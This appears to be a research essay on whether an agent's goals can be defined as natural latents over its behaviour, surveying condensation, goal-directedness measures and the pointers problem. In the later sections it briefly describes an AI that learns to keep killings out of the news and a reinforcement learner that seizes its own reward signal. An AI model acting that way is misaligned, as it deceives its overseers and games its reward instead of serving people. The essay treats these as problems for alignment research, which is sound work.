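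The pair of goal and speed passes both tests, with no mediation error and the same 0.043 bits of redundancy error as before. The latent must include both because a natural latent is by definition "all and only", as Wentworth and Lorell put it, the information that the parts share. It must also include mistaken beliefs and habits if they last from one batch to the next. For example, a cell that compares concentrations over ten seconds will do so in both dishes, which will affect its tracks in each.

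Skill may be less visible than speed, appearing only in how often a system's choices fit its goal. Under the noise rule from inverse planning, halving β lowers that rate from 90 to 75 percent. Suppose half of all systems have the higher β and half the lower. After five choices, an observer who knows the goal still has 0.87 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about which kind a system is, and two batches of five share less than 0.14 bits of information beyond the goal. After a hundred choices, the observer would confuse the two kinds only about one time in fifty, and two batches of that length share most of a bit beyond the goal.

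Longer batches therefore improve redundancy but worsen mediation, because they reveal every other lasting property of the system along with its goal. With long enough batches, the natural latent is whatever part of the system's policy carries over from one batch to the other. This is a problem for the definition, because two bacteria with the same goal but different policies would then have different natural latents. And if skill varies by degrees instead of coming in two kinds, an observer can't determine it exactly from either batch, so even the pair of goal and skill keeps some of the error that Carol's bias had.

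### Acts that suit either goal

Redundancy fails more simply when A and B recommend the same act in every context of a batch. However long the batch is, the observer learns nothing about which goal the system has, and the full bit of uncertainty remains. If only one context in a batch of five separates the goals, the batch is no more informative than a single choice in that context, and 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain.

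Suppose the first batch separates the goals and the second doesn't. In the version without skill, the two batches are then independent, so a second observer can predict both perfectly well with a constant latent. Nobody could recover the goal from that latent.

How often do acts fail to separate goals? van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, introduced a measure that bears on this. *Relevant goal information* is the least information about its goal that an agent has to use, on average, to reach a given level of performance. They compute it by choosing the policy that minimizes

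I(G;A|S) − β × (expected reward)

where A is the agent's next action and S is its present state. This β sets how much reward counts against information, and has nothing to do with the noise parameter in inverse planning.

The agent moves one square at a time through a floor plan of six rooms connected by doorways. Its goal is equally likely to be any empty square in the rooms, and it receives more reward the sooner it gets there. With half the goal information that the best policy uses, the agent still achieves close to 90 percent of that policy's performance.

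How much goal information the agent needs also depends on where it is. It needs little in remote squares and along walls, where most goals require the same move, and often little in doorways, where only two moves are useful. It needs the most in front of doorways and where routes to different doorways cross. The agent can head for such a crossing using little information about which room its goal is in, and only has to choose between the doorways when it arrives.

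The quantity I(G;A|S) is also how much an onlooker learns about the goal from an action. It is zero in states where every goal calls for the same action. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that a policy that uses little goal information looks from outside like a policy for hiding the goal. But the agent picks moves that suit as many goals as possible to limit how much information it processes, not to hide its goal. Van Dijk and colleagues start from the hypothesis that organisms limit the information they process because brains use a lot of energy (about 20 percent of a person's consumption).

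If they are right, organisms' goals will tend to be hard to infer from their behavior except at certain moments, and an observer who samples contexts at random will often get batches that fail redundancy. The observer can fix this by building each batch around enough decision points. In the two-goal example, five per batch are plenty.

A goal may also become visible in stages. A foraging bee at first needs to know only which patch of its habitat it is heading for, and individual flowers start to matter once it arrives. Its outward flight could reveal the patch but not the flower. Across one batch of outward flights and another of visits within the patch, only the patch would be redundant, meaning that it could be inferred from either batch alone.

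### What another observer can still recover

A failure of redundancy does more harm than a failure of mediation. The theorem that a mediator determines every redundant variable doesn't require the redundant variable to mediate. Alice's goal variable can leave plenty of correlation unexplained, and the earlier bound of m + 2r still applies as long as Bob agrees with her predictions about both batches and his own latent mediates between them. Here m is the error of Bob's latent.

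For the system that is fast or slow, for example, G is a poor mediator, with an error of one bit. But Bob's latent has to explain everything the batches share, so it must account for both speed and goal. He might sort systems into four kinds and have no separate word for their goals. Knowing a system's kind would still determine G to within 0.09 bits, the same as in the example without speed.

So if each batch of behavior clearly shows a goal, any observer who fully explains the behavior can express that goal in their own terms, even if the batches also show other things. This may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether another mind's model contains the goal.

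This guarantee isn't enough for a definition, because many other variables have it too. Speed has it, and so does an odd variable M that has one value for fast systems that want A and slow systems that want B, and another value for the rest. M is as redundant as the goal, with the same error of 0.043 bits. Anyone who knows the speed can compute the goal from M, or M from the goal, so an observer who used speed and M would predict behavior just as well as one who used speed and goals. The theorem ensures that the two observers could translate everything they know about the system into each other's terms, but it gives no reason to prefer "goal" to M.

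### Holding skill and beliefs fixed

One way to single out the goal is to compare only systems that are alike in other respects. Let S stand for skill. The conditions become

I(X1;X2|G,S) ≤ m

H(G|X1,S) ≤ r and H(G|X2,S) ≤ r

Among fast systems, the two batches share only the goal, and G is again a natural latent, with an error of 0.043 bits. The same holds among slow systems. M doesn't change this, since within either group it is equivalent to the goal.

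The drawback is that someone has to decide what belongs in S. The mediation error returns if S omits a habit that lasts across both batches. But if S includes too much, it may also include the goal. At the extreme, an observer who holds the whole policy fixed has no uncertainty left for a goal to explain. Choosing the right S requires already having some idea of the difference between a system's goal and the rest of its policy, which is part of what the definition was supposed to provide.

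Beliefs raise a further problem because an observer may not be able to infer them from behavior. Suppose A is in the left box and B is in the right. Half of all systems know this, and the other half believe the reverse and never find out. A system that keeps choosing the left box either wants A and knows where it is, or wants B and is mistaken. Its choices in both batches leave the full bit of uncertainty about what it wants. Given the system's belief, five choices reduce that uncertainty to 0.043 bits.

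The condition is now met, but the missing bit came from the observer's evidence about the system's beliefs, not from its behavior. Baker and colleagues avoided the issue by assuming that the agent sees the entire maze, so its beliefs match its surroundings. That is reasonable for a dot in a small maze, but for most systems of interest, an observer would need separate evidence about beliefs, such as the system's exposure to the relevant facts.

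### Splitting the latent into components

The other repair is to keep everything the batches share but divide it into parts, in the hope that one part is the goal. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* is about when such a division is unique. *Elementary condensation* (2026) presents the theory's claim as roughly that "there is a right answer" to the question of what concepts some data contain. None of the published work on condensation deals with goals, but the theory applies fairly directly to the example of goal and speed.

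*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The only aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If two questions depend on the same facts, those facts should go in a notebook tagged with just those two questions. If they were copied into two separate notebooks, the clerk would fetch them twice whenever a visitor asked both questions. If the notebook had extra tags, the clerk would also fetch it for visitors who asked about something else.

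In the probabilistic version, observables replace the questions and latents replace the notebooks. Each latent contributes to some set of observables. The score for a group of observables is the total entropy of the latents that contribute to any of them, counting only the entropy that each latent adds beyond the latents with broader tags. The score can't be lower than the entropy of the observables in the group. If the two are equal for every group, the condensation is *perfect*.

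*A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) relates condensation to natural latents. Any natural latent gives a condensation with at most double the error, in which one latent contributes to every observable. Conversely, a single condensation can yield many natural latents, each over a different group of observables. Condensation also merges any two latents that contribute to exactly the same observables. When there are only two batches and both show goal and speed, it therefore keeps goal and speed together in one latent and adds nothing.

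Adding a third batch can separate speed from goal. If A and B lie in the same place in that batch, the system's behavior there reveals its speed but not its goal. Speed then contributes to all three batches and goal only to the first two, so they count as separate latents. But this still doesn't single out the goal. The first two batches reveal both speed and goal, so an observer could assign M to those batches instead of the goal and get an equally perfect score.

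A better choice for the fourth batch is an observation of only which option the system finally chose, with no sign of how long it took. This batch reveals the goal but not the speed. M can't replace the goal there, because computing M requires knowing the speed. With this batch included, any two perfect condensations contain the same goal variable.

By one of Eisenstat's theorems, two observers with perfect condensations must agree about each latent taken together with every latent that contributes to all the same observables and more. So they will agree on the goal by itself if no other property appears everywhere the goal does. The goal doesn't have to appear alone in any batch. It could appear with speed in some batches and with a habit in others, as long as neither appears in every batch where the goal does.

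This repair is more useful than conditioning because nobody has to say in advance which property is the goal and which is skill. The two can be told apart by the contexts in which each one matters. Contexts where the same act is best for both goals, which made redundancy fail before, now help to isolate speed.

Perfect condensation is too strict for noisy behavior, since it requires every latent to be exactly recoverable from any one observable it contributes to. With five choices, the score in the fourth batch would be 0.043 bits too high, which is the remaining uncertainty about the goal. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a looser version, *almost perfect condensation*, in which a latent only has to be nearly recoverable from a large enough number of its observables. If the sets of observables that different latents contribute to also differ by enough members,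 two observers' latents should match one to one. Otherwise, each latent of one observer still follows from a small number of the other's.

Eisenstat illustrates this with a collection of dice whose biases are unknown. Each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice, so no observation shows a die by itself, but each die contributes to many observations. With enough observations and a good mix of pairings, each die's bias is still a separate latent. A goal that always shows up mixed with something else might be recoverable in the same way, if the mixture keeps changing.

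The looser theory is unfinished. Eisenstat says that theorems of this kind are provable but that there isn't yet a good reference for the definition, and asks for examples less artificial than the dice. The definition also had no clear connection to the scores, though *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) has since tried to supply one. Demski adds that some of the original assumptions, in particular the rule that clerks must fetch every notebook with a matching tag, are hard to justify except by the results they give.

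Some cases can't be handled well by any condensation, even approximately. Demski gives the reason but no example: *interaction information*, a measure of what three or more variables have in common, can be negative. Suppose one observable shows which of two prizes a system wants, a second shows which of two boxes it thinks prize A is in, and a third shows which box it walks to. If wants and beliefs are independent and evenly balanced, any two of the observables determine the third, but no two share any information. A notebook tagged for two of them would therefore have no shared information to hold, even though the three are not independent.

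That example records each want, belief and act only once. Observing a system in many contexts makes it easier to separate its goal from particular beliefs, because those beliefs affect only some of the choices that reveal the goal. A belief about which box holds the prize, for example, affects choices between boxes but not choices between doors. The way a system turns its wants and beliefs into actions is much harder to separate from its goal, because it affects every act that reveals the goal.

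## What separates an agent from other things with lasting properties

A variable can be a natural latent of what a system does without being a goal. For example, an observer can find a rock's mass by weighing it or by measuring how fast it speeds up under a known push. If mass is all that the two experiments have in common, it is a natural latent over them, just as temperature is over distant chunks of a gas. But neither the rock nor the gas aims at these values.

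The two-goal system is a numerical example of this, with the same arithmetic as two oppositely biased coins. An observer who records only which of two outcomes occurs each time sees the same probabilities from a system that wants A as from a coin biased toward heads. The goal and the coin's bias are natural latents with the same error, 0.043 bits, so no further condition on those probabilities could distinguish the agent from the coin. The missing condition has to use other information, such as what the system's acts do to the world, what the system would do if the world worked differently, or what happens inside it.

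Being natural may still be necessary for being an agent, and Wentworth claims only this when he says that agents are presumably a subset of natural "things". In *The Plan − 2023 Version* he proposed this requirement to repair a common strategy, which is to find a chunk of the world that a program can describe compactly as maximizing some utility, and then infer the utility function from its behavior. He had tried a simplified version of this strategy when he searched for a model inside the equations for *E. coli*. The search failed, and he concluded that the strategy omits constraints that people rely on without noticing. The two candidates are that an agent must be a natural thing and that the variables in its world model must correspond to things in its surroundings.

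### Natural objects, natural kinds and natural goals

To call agents "natural" can mean three different things, because there are three different sets of observables.

A particular agent may be a natural object, as a wooden chair is. At any moment the chair's parts share a position and an orientation, and an observer who knows the chair's shape can work out both from any one part. The shape is a natural latent over time because it stays the same. A bacterium is a natural object in roughly this sense, since its membrane, chromosome and flagella travel together.

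Second, "agent" may be a natural category, as "dog" is. The observables are then large random groups of agents, and the latent is whatever is true of agents in general. Another latent is whether a given individual belongs to the category. For dogs, the observables for that latent are an animal's separate features, because its face, bark or genome alone is enough to identify it as a dog. *A Test Suite for Concepts* lists dogs in general and one dog, Fido, as separate test cases. It puts both under "agentic beings" but says their agency won't matter for a while.

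A reader of that list doubted that "chair" is a natural category, since stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats have only one thing in common, which is that one person can sit on them. "Agent" might have the same problem. A bacterium, a firm and a chess program share no material, shape or size. Someone who hears a bark can infer that there is a dog, but if agents share only the fact that they pursue something, an observer who misses that fact can't infer it from their other features.

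Third, an agent's goal may be natural over batches of its behavior, which is the definition that the rock's mass calls into question.

None of the three claims entails another. A rock is a natural object without a goal. A firm with offices in ten cities may show the same goal in each office's trades, although its parts share no position or shape. Each system's behavior could reveal its goal while the systems had nothing else in common, in which case "agent" would not be a natural category. "Agent" could also be a natural category even if some members had no clear boundary and others changed goals too often for anyone to infer them. Most things heavier than a kilogram are natural objects, but they don't form a natural category.

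A test that could distinguish goals from masses would help with both the second and third claims, because it would identify which latents are goals and therefore which systems have goals.

### Agents as causal mirrors

Thane Ruthenis, who also works on natural abstractions, has proposed that an ideal agent is a *causal mirror*, meaning that its perception and planning are the same operation applied in opposite directions in time.

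Perception works backward from effects to causes. Light reaches a person's eyes, the brain assembles an image and divides it into objects, and the person asks what produced each object. If one object is a news article, the person then asks who wrote it, which events it reports, and what caused those events. Planning also works backward from effects to causes, but the effects are in the future. The agent pictures the outcome it wants and asks what would cause it, then what would cause that, until it reaches an action it can take. Between perception and planning, the agent has to simulate the world forward, because the world changes while it thinks.

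The parallel is partly mathematical. Any utility function u corresponds to a target distribution Q(x) proportional to 2^u(x), which gives high probability to the outcomes the agent likes. If P is the distribution of outcomes that a plan produces, the plan's expected utility is

Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x) + constant

The negative of the sum is the cross-entropy between P and Q. A forecaster reduces it by changing Q to fit the world, while a planner changes the world to fit Q.

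A perfect mirror would infer the state of everything, so it would have to be at least as big as the universe. Real agents compress what they observe into a few abstract causes, and they turn an abstract target into the few actions open to them. Ruthenis expects a theory of natural abstraction to explain how this compression works. Natural latents would then be both the causes that agents infer and the targets they pursue.

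This describes agency more than it provides a test for it, since it gives no procedure for finding a mirror inside a physical system. Ruthenis was also unsure whether it was a real insight. It does, however, distinguish agents from other things in easy cases. A rock that is warm on one side carries a trace of the afternoon's sun, but nothing in the rock works back from an outcome to an act. Nothing in a thermostat does so either, because it follows a fixed rule that somebody else worked out.

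Ruthenis's earlier essay *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, which he labels highly speculative, suggests that fixed rules stop being enough when situations vary too much. A program that plays platform games can get by on rules such as "jump when something flies at you" if all levels are alike. But if abilities and hazards combine in too many ways to memorize, the program has to revise its rules as it plays. On one level, for example, the jump button may also fire a shot, and there may be a vase nearby that the player mustn't break. The program then needs a goal to tell which revisions are improvements.

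### Steering distant outcomes

In *Optimization at a Distance* (2022), Wentworth starts with the example of a rock, which can be said to "want" to do whatever it does. Any system optimizes its own actions in this trivial sense. He therefore proposes to count only the optimization of things "far" from the system, meaning things separated from it by many layers of cause and effect. For example, someone planning a party acts now to influence an event days away.

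The Telephone Theorem implies that only well-conserved information crosses so many layers. Wentworth defines an agent's actions as the conserved summaries that flow out to the distant target, and its observations as those that flow back. This definition excludes the collisions between a person's hair and the air, which leave almost no trace at a distance. It also explains why it hardly matters whether we count the driver or the driver plus the car as the agent, since the summary far away is the same.

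There is an apparent loophole. If a system maximizes a utility u over some distant outcome X, one can always write down an equivalent utility over its actions A:

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

Here do(A) means that the action is set from outside, so only its effects count. Distant optimization is therefore always also nearby optimization. Wentworth replies that the reverse doesn't hold, since many utility functions over actions don't correspond to any utility function over distant things. He later measured steering in bits. For example, narrowing a marble's possible positions from 16 slots to 4 by shaking it takes two bits. He proved that a system can't apply more bits to a distant target than to its own direct outputs.

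One reader pointed out that a person left in a messy room often makes it tidier, whereas a rock in the corner barely changes the room's future. Another objected that bacteria respond to chemicals right next to them. Wentworth answered that a bacterium steers its own future state, which is far away in time. He also said that the post gives only necessary conditions and leaves out whether the steering still works when the environment changes.

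That omission matters. Of the candidate conditions, distance is the easiest to combine with natural latents, since the two share a theorem. One could require that a goal be recoverable from several distant outcomes and that the system have steered those outcomes. This would rule out the rock in the corner but not the Sun, which holds the planets in their orbits from hundreds of millions of kilometers away. An astronomer can calculate the Sun's mass from the size and period of any single orbit, and that mass explains what the orbits have in common, apart from the effects of the planets' slight pull on one another.

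### How well a goal predicts behavior

A different approach is to ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it has a certain goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call their score *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a system that makes one choice among n options, it is

MEG = max over β of E[ log₂ P_β(a|s) − log₂(1/n) ]

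where s is what the system observes and a is what it does. P_β(a|s) is proportional to e^(β × expected utility of a), the noise rule from inverse planning. The average is over what the system really does. The score is thus the number of bits by which the best-fitting goal-seeker out-predicts a random guess. With several choices, the bits add up.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves toward it with probability 0.8. Guessing at random gives a prediction loss of one bit per move. The best-fitting model assigns probability 0.8 to a move toward the cheese, and its average loss is 0.72 bits. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score one bit.

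For any utility function, rescaling the utility doesn't change the score, random behavior scores zero, and so does any goal the system can't affect. Oddly, a chess program that tries as hard as it can to lose counts as exactly as goal-directed toward winning as one that tries to win, because the test allows β to be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because neither program's result is likely to be an accident, and they mention a simple change of sign for anyone who disagrees.

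MEG can tell the two-goal system from the coin if the contexts vary. Suppose Alice wins money whenever a coin that favors heads comes up heads. The coin then scores 0.53 bits toward Alice's winning, the same as a system that picks A nine times in ten. If Alice instead bets on tails half the time, a system with the goal of making her win would change its behavior to match her bets. The coin's behavior stays the same, so its score drops to zero.

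This suggests requiring a goal both to be natural over batches of behavior and to have a high MEG score within each batch, though neither body of work proposes this joint condition. The second requirement doesn't make the first redundant. In the six-room floor plan, the right move from some squares was the same for every destination. If an agent on one of those squares has four available moves and always makes the right one, it scores two bits toward each destination, but its move doesn't reveal which destination it has.

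The joint condition still counts a rolling rock as an agent. If an observer treats the rock's direction as a choice between uphill and downhill, the hypothesis that it wants to be low predicts every move on every slope. This hypothesis earns the maximum score because MEG compares a goal's predictions with random guessing, not with the predictions of physics. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) uses a rock rolling downhill to make a similar point about attributing goals in general.

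To calculate MEG for a known utility function, MacDermott and colleagues start with a guess at β and work out how a goal-seeker with that β would behave. They raise β if the real system earns more utility than this model and lower it if the system earns less. This always converges on the best fit. When the utility function is unknown, they fit a neural network in its place while adjusting β, but this search can get stuck, so the result is only a lower bound. Both methods require running other policies in the system's environment, so records of the system's behavior aren't enough.

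They tried this on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent crosses from the top left corner to the top right and wind sometimes blows it toward a cliff along the top row. The agent's score fell toward zero as it acted at random more often. In a second experiment they enlarged the target area. Scores for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one target square to 21.4 with two (in natural-logarithm units of 1.44 bits each), because doing well on an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying. With the utility function unknown, the score fell only from 34.3 to 32.1, because the agent always went to the nearest target square and a narrower goal therefore described its behavior better than the true reward did.

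A theorem in the same work generalizes this problem. If a system's actions affect a distant outcome T only through a nearer variable S, its MEG score toward S is at least as high as its score toward T. For example, if a bacterium's swimming affects its number of descendants only through the food it absorbs, it will look at least as directed toward food as toward descendants. At the limit, every deterministic policy gets a perfect score toward its own actions, which is the same problem as with Wentworth's rock. An observer looking for distant goals therefore has to exclude the system's actions and choose the target variables by some means other than MEG.

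### Agents or devices

Rolling rocks call for a comparison with a mechanical explanation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make that comparison with Bayes' rule. An observer considers two families of explanation for a system's behavior. A *device* is a table of responses to inputs, and an *agent* is a goal plus some rate of error in pursuing it. If both families start out equally likely, then

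P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the probability of the observed behavior, averaged over all the members of that family.

A system counts as an agent if describing its goal is more economical than describing its mechanism, whether or not anything inside it plans. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" is about as short as "keep the room at 20 degrees". The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well without looking ahead. It still counts as an agent, because "it wants to win" is shorter than the very long list of numbers that describes it mechanically.

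Orseau and colleagues tested the formula by moving a triangle around a small grid with four colored balloons. A device could respond only to its own last move and the contents of the next square, which allows about 10^14 possible tables of responses. An agent wanted one of the four balloons. When the triangle went in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. A detour that took 66 steps instead of 36 still favored an agent, at nearly 100,000 to one, because a table of responses is an even worse explanation for a long and difficult route. A path that headed for one balloon and then turned toward another was attributed to an agent only because Orseau and colleagues had allowed agents' goals to change.

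The method has no category for things that are neither agents nor devices. It assigned a 92 percent probability of being a device to a triangle that moved at random, although neither family predicted the triangle's motion well.

The label "agent or device" can be a component of a natural latent, since it is a lasting property that may show in every batch of behavior. The straight run to the balloon leaves about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the label, while the random walk leaves 0.40. If batches like the straight run are typical, the label is redundant, and anyone who explains everything the batches share can work it out. But the theorem assumes that the other observer makes the same predictions, and those predictions depend on which tables and goals Orseau and colleagues put in the two families. With a different list of devices, the triangle might get a different label.

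A longer list of devices doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the observer allows every possible program as a device and favors short ones. One of those programs is a general interpreter that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the interpreter to the description. Once the agent hypothesis leads by that much, further evidence can't increase its lead. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing programs that take a long time to run, which makes the interpreter a less favored device.

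### Adapting when actions have new effects

All of these tests can wrongly count a lucky fit as a purpose. For example, a rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that a method based only on what a system does might classify this rock as an agent. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock would be no different if the pipe were wider, but a firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

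Their procedure uses experiments to find agents. Besides ordinary variables, such as a mouse's position, the causal model has *mechanism variables* that set how each ordinary variable depends on the others. In one example, a mouse on ice slides the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on its right with probability 0.9. An experimenter changes that probability to 0.1 and gives the mouse time to learn. If the mouse now tends to go left, its decision rule depends on where the cheese is likely to be.

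A further step distinguishes what the mouse wants from what it uses. The experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. The experimenter also checks that the mouse stops responding once its decisions have no effects at all. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal, assuming that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make all the necessary changes in a way the agent can learn about.

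A thermostat fails the test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the replacement, so the thermostat together with its designers passes. Likewise, a trained network whose connections no longer change is usually not an agent, but the network together with its training process is. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight about simple agents, which get much of their purpose from whatever made them.

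Combining adaptation with natural latents is more complicated than it looks. Suppose, as an invented example, that one lever delivers A and another delivers B, until someone swaps what they deliver and gives the system time to notice. The system is equally likely to be any of four kinds. One kind wants A and another wants B, and both change levers after the swap. The other two have a habit of pulling either the left lever or the right one. Each pull fits the system's goal or habit with probability 0.9.

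If one batch comes from before the swap and the other from after it, a natural latent has nothing to capture. The first batch shows which lever the system favored at first, the second shows which one it favored later, and across the four kinds these are independent. An observer can tell whether the system is an agent only by comparing the two batches, which is the opposite of redundancy, where either batch alone would be enough.

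To fix this, every batch has to include an experiment, the swap, as well as observations. With five pulls before the swap and five after, each batch leaves about 0.09 bits of uncertainty about which of the four kinds the system is, and the batches are independent given the kind. The kind is then a natural latent. By the theorem that a mediator determines every redundant variable, any observer who makes the same predictions and fully explains what the batches share can tell whether the system adapts and what it wants, with at most about 0.17 bits of uncertainty.

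This is the most promising way to complete the definition, because it excludes the coin, the Sun and the rock in the pipe without considering how economical a description is. But an observer could still describe the habitual system as wanting to pull the left lever, unless a condition like Wentworth's rules out goals about a system's own acts. Speed or skill would also still show up in every batch. And MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton's procedure depends on which variables the modeler labels as mechanisms. They give two versions of essentially the same causal model, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version with such labels.

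MacDermott and colleagues' own score has the opposite weakness, because it covers only the situations that a system gets into. Two nearly identical policies can therefore receive very different scores if their first moves lead them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring a system under experimental changes might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

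The four tests classify familiar systems differently. The works discuss the rock under every test except MEG, the thermostat under the last two, and the bacterium under the first. The remaining entries apply the definitions to cases the works don't discuss.

| System | Steers distant outcomes | MEG score | Agent or device | Adapts to new effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Not usually | Zero at rest, maximal when rolling downhill | Device | No |
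| Thermostat | Yes, the room's later temperature | Maximal for temperature | Borderline | Only with its designers |
| *E. coli* | Yes, its own later position | Low for each tumble, but it adds up | Borderline, since its rule is short | Probably only with the evolution that shaped it |
| Chess program | Yes, the end of the game | High for winning | Agent | Yes if it searches and receives the new rules, no if it is a fixed network |

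### Newer measures

Later work has mostly extended these tests to modern AI systems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) builds on ideas close to those of Orseau and colleagues, but examines a policy's internals as well as its behavior and tries the method in environments more complex than small grids.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the problem of skill by comparing how well a language model does on a task with how well it could have done by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than random. One task is to build towers of blocks, which requires measuring each block's height. A model that measures badly will build poor towers but can still score 1 if it does its best. MEG, by contrast, gives a clumsy mouse a lower score than a deft one even if both are trying equally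 hard. The paper's method resembles holding skill fixed when testing whether a goal is a natural latent, and it has the same drawback, since someone has to list the relevant abilities and measure them separately. The instructions also give the model its task, so the score measures how fully it pursues an assigned goal and provides little evidence about which goals it has otherwise.

Critics doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness scores show only how well a formal model fits a system.

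*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its notion of *functional agency* on Kenton and colleagues' definition. One of the three conditions for functional agency is that a system can represent how its actions relate to their outcomes. Behaving the right way in experiments is not enough to meet this condition. A chess program that searches through possible moves has such a representation, but a thermostat does not.

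## Goals as variables in the agent's own model of the world

A chess program that searches through possible moves has a model of the board and prefers positions that lead to checkmate, which is a variable in that model. Someone who watches its games and concludes that it wants to win is using a different variable, one in their own model that summarizes the program's behavior. An observer's variable may have no counterpart inside the system. For example, *E. coli* swims as if it wanted sugar, but nothing obvious in its chemistry represents sugar elsewhere in the dish. A counterpart may also exist but differ from what the observer supposes. Two gardeners may water and prune the same way, although one is thinking about the plants and the other about the neighbors' opinion.

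An agent that plans has to compare outcomes in its own variables, so its goal can only be about things that its model contains.

### The pointers problem

Suppose a woman plants a tree in a park, moves abroad, and wants the tree to stay healthy. She cares about the real tree, so forged photographs of green leaves wouldn't give her what she wants. But "the tree" and "healthy" are latent variables in her model, and she inferred both from what she saw and touched.

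In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth describes the difficulty for an idealized agent that picks the action a with the highest

E[u(X) | do(a)]

where u is its utility function and X stands for the variables in its model, most of which it never observes. The inputs to u can't be complete physical states of the world, because people cared about trees long before anyone knew about atoms. They can't be the agent's own estimates either, or the woman would be content with the forgeries. They have to be the true values of variables in her model, and it is unclear what a "true value" is if the model is wrong. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, no state of the world satisfies that wish. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, if any, such variables correspond to.

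The problem matters in practice to anyone who wants to help another person. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds with mass graves in the news near the bottom but can't object to killings that no picture shows, so the AI learns to keep killings out of the news. If the AI instead asked the person to rank its possible actions, the person might not foresee their effects or even have the concepts to understand them, as a premodern thinker had no concept of genetic engineering. The AI would inherit the person's mistakes if it adopted their model of the world, but a better model may have no variable for what the person cares about.

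Natural latents help explain how two people with different models can mean the same thing by a variable, provided the variable is natural. Suppose disease shows in both a tree's leaves and its roots, so that carefully examining either would settle whether the tree is healthy. Health is then redundant over leaves and roots. A woman might think about the tree's health, while a botanist might think about fungi and sap. If he makes the same predictions about leaves and roots as she does, and his variables mediate between the leaves and the roots, then by the theorem about mediators his variables nearly determine the tree's health. They can therefore mean the same thing by "healthy". She doesn't need to dig up the roots for this to hold, because the observables are parts of the tree and not her own sensations.

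The theorem doesn't help with ghosts, which have no parts to examine. It also assumes that both minds make the same predictions, but people usually want help from someone who predicts better than they do. Some things people value also leave few traces. A smile may hide misery, and misery that shows in only one place isn't redundant. Even when two minds share a variable, the theorem doesn't explain why the woman cares about the tree's health and not its height, which is just as natural.

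### Reward as evidence about values

In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell proposed that a person's values are a latent variable in that person's model of the world. They start by observing that people seem to have beliefs about their own values and to learn about them. Someone might think she values power, for example, and then find that she is much more squeamish than she expected about stepping on others to get it.

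If people learn about their values, some kind of fact must count as evidence about them, yet David Hume warned against inferring what ought to be from what is. Wentworth and Lorell propose that this evidence is reward, the signals in the brain that mark experiences as good or bad. In their account, the brain infers values from rewards roughly as it infers that a ball is present from light and pressure.

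A reader of Wentworth's *What Is the Alignment Problem* (2025) disputed the first step, suggesting that people who say "I thought I wanted this, but I didn't" often hadn't yet worked out or decided whether they wanted it. If so, there was no earlier fact for them to be wrong about. The step to reward is also more of a best guess than a deduction, since other things could serve as evidence. Wentworth calls the model "hand-wavy" but roughly correct, because he knows of no other that fits what people are like.

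The idea that the brain treats reward as evidence about value explains why most people don't want to spend their lives stimulating their own reward signals, which researchers call *wireheading*. A standard reinforcement learning system learns to get as much reward as it can, so its best possible plan would be to seize control of the signal. A system that treats reward as evidence gains nothing by doing this, just as a driver can't fill the tank by bending the needle of the fuel gauge. Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt had earlier proposed an idealized version of such a system, called Value Reinforcement Learning. Treating reward as evidence can also explain how people acquire new values. If rewards keep arriving around sports cars and the brain's existing values don't explain them, the brain can account for them by assigning a high value to sports cars.

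### Values as fictional characters

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* that if values are a latent variable, the variable needn't refer to anything outside the rewards. Harry Potter doesn't physically exist, but many books and films are much easier to predict for someone who thinks of them as depicting the same boy. Readers can discover things about him and be wrong about him. Similarly, a person's values exist to the extent that a consistent set of values compactly describes that person's rewards. They point out that whether such a set exists is an empirical question, and that if none does, someone who denies that people have values is right.

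A latent can be useful even if no one could, in principle, find out its exact value. An example from Wentworth and Lorell's side of the discussion under the essay is a model of a gas in which temperature sets the spread of the particles' velocities. Even someone who knew every velocity would remain slightly unsure of the temperature, and the model contains nothing else to measure.

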